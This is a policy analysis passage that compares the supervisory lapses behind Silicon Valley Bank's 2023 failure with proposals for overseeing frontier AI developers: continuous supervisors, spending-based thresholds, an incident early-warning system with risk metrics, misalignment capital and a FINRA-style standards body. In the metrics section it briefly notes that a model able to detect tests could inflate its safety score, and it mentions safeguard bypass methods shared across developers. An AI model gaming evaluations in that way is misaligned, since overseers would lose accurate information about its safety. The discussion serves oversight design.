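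| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Deducted from capital | Bank could leave them out |
| Plan for the parent company's failure | From July 2019 | None |

SVB would have faced the full liquidity requirement and the deduction from capital only because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion from 2020. The bank might have kept its exposure below that level to avoid them.

The Fed also doubled the size at which a bank moved to its large-bank supervisors, from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Once a bank passed that size, it had long transition periods to meet the new requirements. Those periods might suit a bank that grows by 5 per cent a year, but SVB grew by about 72 per cent a year between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion.

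### How safe bonds lost money

SVB invested most of its new deposits in long-term securities while interest rates were very low. Many were bonds from the US government and its agencies, which were very unlikely to default but could still fall in value.

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a bond that pays $1.50 a year for ten years and then returns the $100. If interest rates rise to 4 per cent, a buyer can get $4 a year from a new bond, so the old one is worth only:

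1.5 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 + 100 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ = $79.72

A similar bond with one year left would still be worth $97.60, because its owner could soon reinvest the money at the higher rate.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, including $40 million of the ten-year bonds, and $8 million of capital. If it has to sell the bonds, it loses $8.1 million and is insolvent. If it keeps them, it gets all its money back when they mature. But if it must pay depositors 4 per cent to stop them leaving, it loses $1 million a year for ten years, and those losses are also worth $8.1 million today.

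Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intended to hold them to maturity. *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that these bonds accounted for 85 per cent of SVB's losses on securities. Its other bonds had lost about $2.5 billion by the end of 2022, which implies total losses of roughly $17 billion, more than SVB's common equity of $13.7 billion, as regulators measured it.

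Other banks had this problem too. The same report cites a study in which 10 per cent of banks had larger unrealised losses than SVB and 10 per cent had less capital. Only 1 per cent had a higher share of uninsured deposits.

### The run

On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two days' withdrawals would have equalled about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

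Many of SVB's depositors were technology firms that shared venture capital investors and could spread alarm on social media within hours, which made them a common exposure inside a single bank. SVB's funding had looked comparatively stable to supervisors because their standard measure of "core" deposits excluded only certain kinds, such as large fixed-term deposits.

On 12 March, to protect the wider financial system, the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed. The government had put SVB in its lightest tier for large banks, but it treated the bank's failure as a systemic risk.

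### What supervisors knew

According to the Fed's April 2023 review, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. These findings are formal notices of problems that a bank must fix. SVB's ratings had been much better than one would expect for a bank with so many open findings.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" |
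| July 2021 | Rated its parent company satisfactory in every category |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity management |
| May 2022 | Told the parent company that its risk management was "not effective" |
| August 2022 | Rated governance "Deficient-1", but liquidity and capital satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the bank's interest-rate models |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

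SVB moved to the large-bank programme in February 2021, but the Federal Reserve had not planned the transition. About eight people had supervised the bank before the move. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more staff that March, and the team had 15 full-time members at the end of 2022. Scheduled supervision hours had fallen by over 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

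The new team considered a "Deficient-1" rating for governance in autumn 2021. Officials decided that they needed more evidence, because the previous team had called the firm satisfactory only a few months earlier. The old rating thus made it harder to correct the old rating. (The San Francisco Fed had good ratings too. Staff in Washington rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.)

SVB's own tests also gave plenty of warning. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its liquidity stress test, and its managers switched to less conservative assumptions. Supervisors accepted the description of the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a regulation and they should have demanded immediate action. In mid-February 2023 a briefing for the Fed's board named SVB as a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks". The run on the bank began about three weeks later.

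### Lighter rules or weak follow-through

The older rules would probably not have saved SVB if it had kept the same balance sheet. Deducting losses on its available-for-sale bonds would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the 7 per cent it needed. The bank would have been about $14 billion short of the full liquidity requirement in February 2023, but customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw more than $140 billion.

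An earlier stress test might not have helped either. SVB lost money because interest rates rose, and *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, from the Congressional Research Service, points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling rates.

A better argument for the older rules is that they might have changed SVB's balance sheet. The bank would have fallen short of the full liquidity requirement every month from March 2022, and would have had to publish its ratio each quarter. Managers might have held more cash, and customers might have noticed the problem sooner. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* claims only that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made the bank more resilient.

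Weak follow-through by supervisors seems the more important cause. Sixteen months before the run, they told SVB that its liquidity management was inadequate, and they didn't need the older rules to press the bank harder.

However, the two causes are partly connected. Staff told the reviewers that, after 2018, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. No formal policy required this. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called such conclusions the review's most interesting and most nebulous. Michael Barr, the Fed official who oversaw the review, had helped design the Dodd-Frank Act, so he was not a neutral judge of later changes to it.

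#### Critics of the Fed's explanation

The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, argued in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. The rate rises did cause the bond losses, but most banks survived the rises, and supervisors are supposed to check that a bank can survive a change in rates.

Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the Senate, went further, saying that virtually all the supervisors' recommendations concerned processes and models, and that none addressed the actual danger from SVB's funding and bonds. The Fed's list of the 31 findings largely supports him. More than a dozen were about computer systems and data, six were about liquidity management, and one was about interest-rate models. SVB had also reported the market value of its bonds every quarter.

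The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objected in its *U.S. Chamber Letter to Federal Reserve Board on Holistic Capital Review* that there was no evidence for higher capital and liquidity requirements. It noted that the review also blamed managers and supervisors. The capital figures offer some support for this objection, more than the liquidity figures do.

### Changes to supervision in 2025 and 2026

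American regulators have since moved towards lighter supervision. Some of the changes answer Kupiec's complaint.

In August 2026 two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Their rule also raises the threshold for formal criticism and gives banks more responsibility for managing smaller risks, according to Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026).

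SVB's record can be used to argue both for and against telling supervisors to focus on material risks. Examiners might have acted sooner if they had spent less time on computer access and more on bonds. But the Fed's supervisors did not consider interest rates a material risk at SVB until late 2022, so such an instruction might have led them to focus on other risks. A higher bar for criticism could also bring back the delays of 2021 and 2022, when supervisors knew about problems but kept gathering evidence.

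The Fed also adopted a change to its ratings in November 2025. A large bank used to need satisfactory marks for capital, liquidity and governance to count as "well managed". Under the new rule, it can have one "Deficient-1" and still qualify. Supporters argued that one weakness should not outweigh sound finances. SVB's ratings in August 2022 would have met the new standard.

By June 2026, about 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, 2026). The definition of "well managed" had changed in between, so the two figures are hard to compare and the rise is poor evidence that banks are better run.

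On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would make the test more transparent and capital requirements less volatile.

Banks will find it easier to plan under this system, but their capital requirements will respond more slowly to new dangers. If a bank's projected loss of capital doubles from 3 to 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the average in the first year is only 4.5 per cent. Annual comments on the Fed's models may expose mistakes, but they also give banks more chance to prepare for the test. Bernanke had the same worry about full disclosure.

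### Raising the bar for non-banks

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can put a non-bank under the Fed's supervision, voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose making this harder to do. The proposal would replace the council's 2023 guidance and largely restore its 2019 approach, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. The council would first try to address a risky activity across the market, and would turn to a single company only after further steps. These include a cost-benefit test and an assessment of how likely the company is to get into distress, according to another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell.

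The proposal does not appear to be final as of December 2026. The council was still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) records votes on the budget and minutes at the next meeting, on 29 September, but none on the guidance.

Paul Atkins, who chairs the US securities regulator and sits on the council, called designation "misguided from the start" in a speech that the CLS Blue Sky Blog published in December 2025. He feared an activist council could use designation to punish companies. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) opposes the proposal. It says non-banks originate two-thirds of mortgages with almost no federal oversight, and that firms will take more risk if they have less reason to fear designation.

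Starting with activities makes sense when risk is spread across many firms and no single one matters much, as with America's 44,000 mortgage brokers. It would have worked less well for AIG, because one company sold the swaps and no regulator had clear authority over them. The distress test also shares a weakness with ARROW's formula. Few people in 2006 would have thought AIG likely to fail, so the test could have excluded it when designation would have been most useful.

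The immediate effect may be small, because the council has not designated a company since the insurer MetLife in December 2014 (American Banker, *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*). CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said it had no company to consider. Other committees continued to monitor risks, and the inspectors suggested changing the charter.

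### How long the corrections lasted

Congress loosened the Dodd-Frank Act less than eight years after passing it. The response to SVB was shorter-lived. In 2023 regulators proposed rules that would have largely undone the lighter tiers for banks above $100 billion, according to Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023), and made it easier to designate non-banks. The main capital proposal had not taken effect when the agencies' leadership began to change in 2025. By September 2026, three and a half years after the run, regulators were loosening requirements instead.

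Fading memories explain only part of this. The council changed its guidance on designation in 2019 and 2023 and proposed to change it again in 2026, each time in the direction that the president's party favoured. Not every relaxation is a mistake, since closer supervision costs money and can restrict lending. Two episodes in one country are also too few to show how long reforms usually last.

Much of the post-crisis correction has also survived. SVB's common equity was 12.1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets shortly before it failed, while RBS's would have been about 2 per cent at the end of 2007 under the stricter modern definition.

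Supervisors' willingness to challenge banks seems to have been less durable than the capital rules. Regulators had to publish the 2019 tiers and invite comments, so critics could object before the tiers took effect. But the public learned only from the Fed's review of SVB's failure how far supervision hours at the bank had fallen and how reluctant staff had become to act.

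## Supervisory designs proposed for frontier AI

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could read its internal records and order it to change, but still acted too late. Some proposals would give officials similar access to AI developers. Others try to address what bank supervisors missed before 2007, especially the risks firms shared.

### Continuous supervision

Wills proposes that lawmakers ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases,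 revoke a licence.

Officials would then depend less on what developers chose to tell them and could learn about unannounced models that a company used internally. The full version of the argument, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that giving officials so much discretion is risky. It would limit supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could achieve it.

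A more intensive version would give each developer its own permanent team, as the Federal Reserve did for America's eight largest bank holding companies. In 2014 each team had 15 to 20 people. A team that follows one company for years learns how it works and whom to ask, and is less likely to miss a danger that arises between inspections. This is affordable because only a few American companies work at the frontier. Five teams of 20 would total 100 people, nearly three times the number in the European Commission's model evaluation unit, and fees on the developers could pay for them.

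The main danger is capture, in which supervisors come to serve the companies they oversee. Wills thinks this is most likely when those companies pay much higher salaries than the government, as AI developers do. Supervisors who spend every week with a company's staff may also start to share its views. Bank regulators try to prevent this by rotating supervisors between firms and making them wait before they take a job in the industry. But rotation can also weaken supervision. Northern Rock had three heads of supervision in under three years, and none of them met its senior managers.

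Another defence is to have one team examine the same issue at several developers. This seems the most useful, because it could also reveal weaknesses that developers share, such as reliance on the same faulty test. A team devoted to one company might miss these, however well it knew that company.

As supporters of close supervision can reply, every regulator depends on companies for information, and one with less access is easier to mislead. But access doesn't make officials willing to use what they learn. Wills also sees an advantage in letting companies earn lighter oversight by sharing information. This is very close to the FSA's regulatory dividend, which RBS earned largely by becoming easier to deal with. An AI supervisor could reward candour more safely, for example by reducing penalties for problems that developers report themselves, while watching them just as closely.

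### Rules that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should select companies to regulate, rather than models or uses. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be, which could range from disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

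A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement to spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the threshold.

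Training compute is also hard to define. Officials would have to decide whether it includes the computing power used to create synthetic training data or to test training methods that failed. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers in two states could reasonably disagree about whether the rules should cover the second model.

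A law that covered any model showing a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to look for one, because finding one would bring them under the law. A spending test avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on what the developer finds.

Rules for the whole company can also cover dangers that no single model poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Both might pass separate assessments, even though they could be dangerous together. Other such dangers include a developer guarding its research secrets badly or failing to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems.

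Under this approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the systems it was training, storing or using, so officials wouldn't need to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research among three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking. The split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

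They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. They argue that the frontier would still need its own rules and that society should invest heavily in defences, but they admit they have no very good answer for the smaller developers. Entity-based regulation would therefore make it harder to move a risky activity from one part of a company to another, as banks did with conduits, but it would do little about a danger spread across thousands of small firms.

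Covering the whole company also isn't enough if the supervisor's legal duty is too narrow, as it was with AIG.

California and New York partly take this approach by placing their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would avoid those duties but would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule.

### An early-warning system for the whole sector

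Mehta proposes a system for spotting dangers that build up across several developers. At first it would cover only the models that developers use internally. Anyone inside or outside a company who found a danger would send a standardized report to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass it to the working group for that type of threat, which would already have agreed how to respond.

The coordinator would also look for patterns, such as a method of bypassing safeguards that worked on two developers' models. This could have helped in the summer of 2026, when four developers disclosed security-test incidents separately over about seven weeks.

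#### Three measures

Mehta would also set each model's safeguards using three measures, much as risk weights help to set a bank's capital. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

A model's score is C × A × R, where C is its effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. Autonomy and reach are each measured on a scale where 1 is the highest level in the sector. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ effective operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 8 × 10²⁵. A model sealed off from the outside world would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models.

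Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the testers are independent and have good access to the model. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts five times as much as an hour with only a customer's access. Suppose a developer's own testers have full access and an independence weight of 0.5, while outside testers have a customer's access and an independence weight of 1. A thousand hours of testing would then count as 500 for the developer's team and 200 for the outsiders. To get more credit for each hour of outside testing, developers would have to give outsiders more access.

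The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely during long tasks and under hostile prompts. A high ECAR, little testing or a low robustness score would lead to stricter controls, such as network isolation, slower deployment or an independent audit. Requirements would also tighten for every major developer when the sector's capabilities were rising unusually fast, much as the countercyclical buffer works for banks.

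#### Whether anyone can measure them yet

Developers could start counting red-team hours now, although the weights would be guesses. The other two measures are harder. Developers know how much compute they used in training, but there is no agreed way to score autonomy or reach. A model that can detect tests could also get an inflated robustness score.

The scales for autonomy and reach measure each model relative to others, a weakness they share with the surcharge for globally important banks. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would stay the same. If only one rival released a model twice as autonomous as any before it, the model in the example would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and its ECAR would halve, although it would be no less dangerous. Mehta sees this rescaling as an advantage, and would also track benchmark results and tests of dangerous abilities,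 which might reveal changes that the scores don't show.

Mehta acknowledges that the measurements needed to compare links between developers do not exist. Bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how closely banks were connected. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could look rigorous while giving false assurance. AI capability has no equivalent of the accounts that an auditor can check against a bank's transactions, and no central bank can step in if the safeguards fail.

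The reasonable reply is that a pilot would test and correct the measures before anyone relied on them. The reporting system seems worth having even if all three measures fail, because the coordinator could notice a shared flaw without calculating a score. But the coordinator would also gain sensitive information that a government could misuse, for example to punish a developer it disliked. Mehta would set legal limits on how officials could use the data and make the system expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

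The system would start as a voluntary pilot, since neither of the two American agencies that Mehta suggests can require developers to report AI incidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that volunteers may do too little because a developer must pay for all of its own preparation for a sector-wide emergency, even though everyone benefits. Mengesha suggests that developers and other organisations tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs.

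### Testing AI traders together

In finance, supervisors could test for shared failure by giving every large firm that trades with AI the same scenario, such as an 8 per cent fall in share prices in an hour. Each firm would report what its systems would buy or sell. Supervisors would add up the orders, estimate how much further prices would fall, and run the test again at the new prices. A plan to sell £2 billion of shares might look sensible for one firm but could start a fire sale if 30 firms did the same.

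Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model how much damage such a spiral could do. In their model, investors who use AI share some of the same errors, and their trades affect the prices from which the AI systems later learn. The strength of this loop is:

r = φρβ ÷ λ′

Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how alike their signals are, β is the strength of the feedback, and λ′ reflects how far trades move prices. The loop multiplies losses in an extreme event by 1 ÷ (1 − r). Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes those losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. If regulators could cut r from 0.35 to 0.175 by making the systems less alike, the extra loss would fall from 54 to 21 per cent.

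Meng and Chen examined the holdings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024 for evidence that AI-driven investors make the same mistakes together. Among managers they classed as AI-driven, returns were about as widely spread in stressed markets as in calm ones. Among the others, the spread grew by 41 per cent under stress. These results fit the idea, but the data are quarterly and cover few crises. Meng and Chen also infer how many investors use AI from how similar investors' holdings have become, and that similarity could have other causes.

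These estimates are too uncertain to set a capital requirement, but a stress test doesn't need them, because supervisors would see directly how the firms' systems responded. The results could go out of date whenever a firm changed its model, so supervisors would have to repeat the test often. That should be easier than repeating a bank stress test, since much of the work is running software on invented prices.

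Meng and Chen also worry that people will lose the skill to trade without AI. A good test would therefore show what each firm could still do if its staff had to switch the system off.

### Overseeing shared suppliers

Many banks can depend on one AI company that no financial regulator supervises. Britain's critical third parties regime, created by a 2023 law, partly addresses this by letting the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then set standards for the services these suppliers sell to financial firms and demand information about them. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any AI developer or other supplier.

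A bank can't fix a model that belongs to someone else, and may not know its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would therefore keep the bank primarily responsible but give duties to others in the supply chain, according to what each knows and can control. (Microsoft, which supplies cloud and AI services to many banks, funded the research.)

Designation could lead banks to think the government has approved a supplier, and to rely on it even more. Keeping banks responsible for their choice of supplier would reduce this danger. The regime's narrow purpose is harder to fix, because a financial regulator would look at an AI developer's services to banks and have little reason to examine the rest of its work.

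Regulators would also need to find out which suppliers matter. Banks often get AI through other companies' software, so regulators would have to ask those companies which models they use.

In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board warned that frontier models could make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The board wants financial supervisors to take these risks into account (Roux, 2026, *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*). A bank could suffer such an attack even if it used no AI.

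### Capital against misalignment

Another proposal, taken more directly from banking, would require developers to hold capital against the risk that a model is misaligned. A developer that took larger risks would need more money from its shareholders, so it would have a reason to make its models safer. It could also afford to compensate people if something went wrong.

Deciding how much capital to require would be difficult. Suppose a developer had to hold enough to survive the worst year in a thousand, the standard behind the Basel II formula. It would need $50 billion to cover a $50 billion accident if it put the yearly chance of that accident at 1 in 500, but nothing if it put the chance at 1 in 2,000. No record of past disasters could show which estimate was right. The developer would have a strong incentive to choose the lower one, and German banks understated their borrowers' risk for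 much smaller savings.

Regulators could instead set the requirement as a fixed share of each developer's spending, much as the leverage ratio sets a bank's minimum capital as a share of its assets. A developer couldn't lower its requirement by making optimistic estimates of its risk, but being more careful wouldn't lower it either.

Bank capital also absorbs losses that fall on the bank. Most of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people outside the developer, so the developer's capital would help them only if the law required the developer to compensate them. Capital could work quite well for a $200 million accident at a customer's business. In a catastrophe that killed many people, it would help little, except through any caution it had encouraged beforehand. Mehta's buffers avoid part of this problem because they consist of testing and controls rather than money.

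### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the body would check frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary.

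Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of the story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the new body would report to the SEC. Technology executives had complained that the government's recent steps to slow the release of advanced models were arbitrary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and government would converge on the idea and that its success would depend on the details of the design.

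Proposals for supervising frontier AI did not converge. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's Chinese report on the negotiations, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have no government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* described earlier talks between the three companies. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, as The Straits Times reported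 in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The authority would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. They did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, and some in the industry feared that the standards would shut such developers out of the market.

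#### How far to trust it

An industry body could pay enough to hire experts, and it could compare several developers. Each developer also has a reason to care about the others' conduct, because one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. His concern about White House control is fair, because American financial policy has often changed with the president.

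In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Even the FSA, a public regulator with legal powers, trusted RBS's managers too much. A body that three developers set up to judge themselves would have even less independence. The companies modeled their plan on FINRA but included no equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA, so nobody outside the industry could overrule a lenient decision.

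Common standards could also spread a common mistake, if every developer relied on the same accredited tests.

Adding a government overseer would raise a legal question, because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier examines whether an AI version of FINRA would survive a constitutional challenge, and argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging developers' safeguards (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Letting a public agency review the private body's important decisions would make that body easier to defend in court and harder for the industry to control.

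#### Where the American proposals stand

In early December 2026, the government-backed watchdog proposed in July was still a proposal, and Congress was considering a different approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one of them a discussion draft, that would each create a public regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

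The White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could find problems that a developer had missed or played down, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer an undemanding one. The audits' value therefore depends heavily on who accredits the auditors. If the companies' new authority does so, the industry will both approve and hire its own auditors.

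### Proposals and laws compared

Much of the enacted legislation deals with developers one at a time. Even that legislation is at an early stage, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its own will matter well beyond the state.

| Blind spot | Correction in banking | Nearest AI proposal | What is law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Joint stress tests and bodies that watch the whole system | Mehta's early-warning system, and joint tests of AI traders | No joint tests of AI developers. The EU and California require each developer to report serious incidents |
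| Correlated failure through a shared supplier | British power to oversee critical suppliers | Designating AI developers under that power | The power exists, but the Treasury had designated nobody by January 2026 |
| Thresholds and the perimeter | Power to designate non-banks, and surcharges based on more than size | Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test | Revenue tests in California and, from January 2027, New York. The EU can designate models below its compute threshold |
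| Reliance on firms' own assessments | More supervisors, official stress-test models and the leverage ratio | Wills's supervisors, and independent auditors | The EU can demand documents and evaluate models. California requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors |
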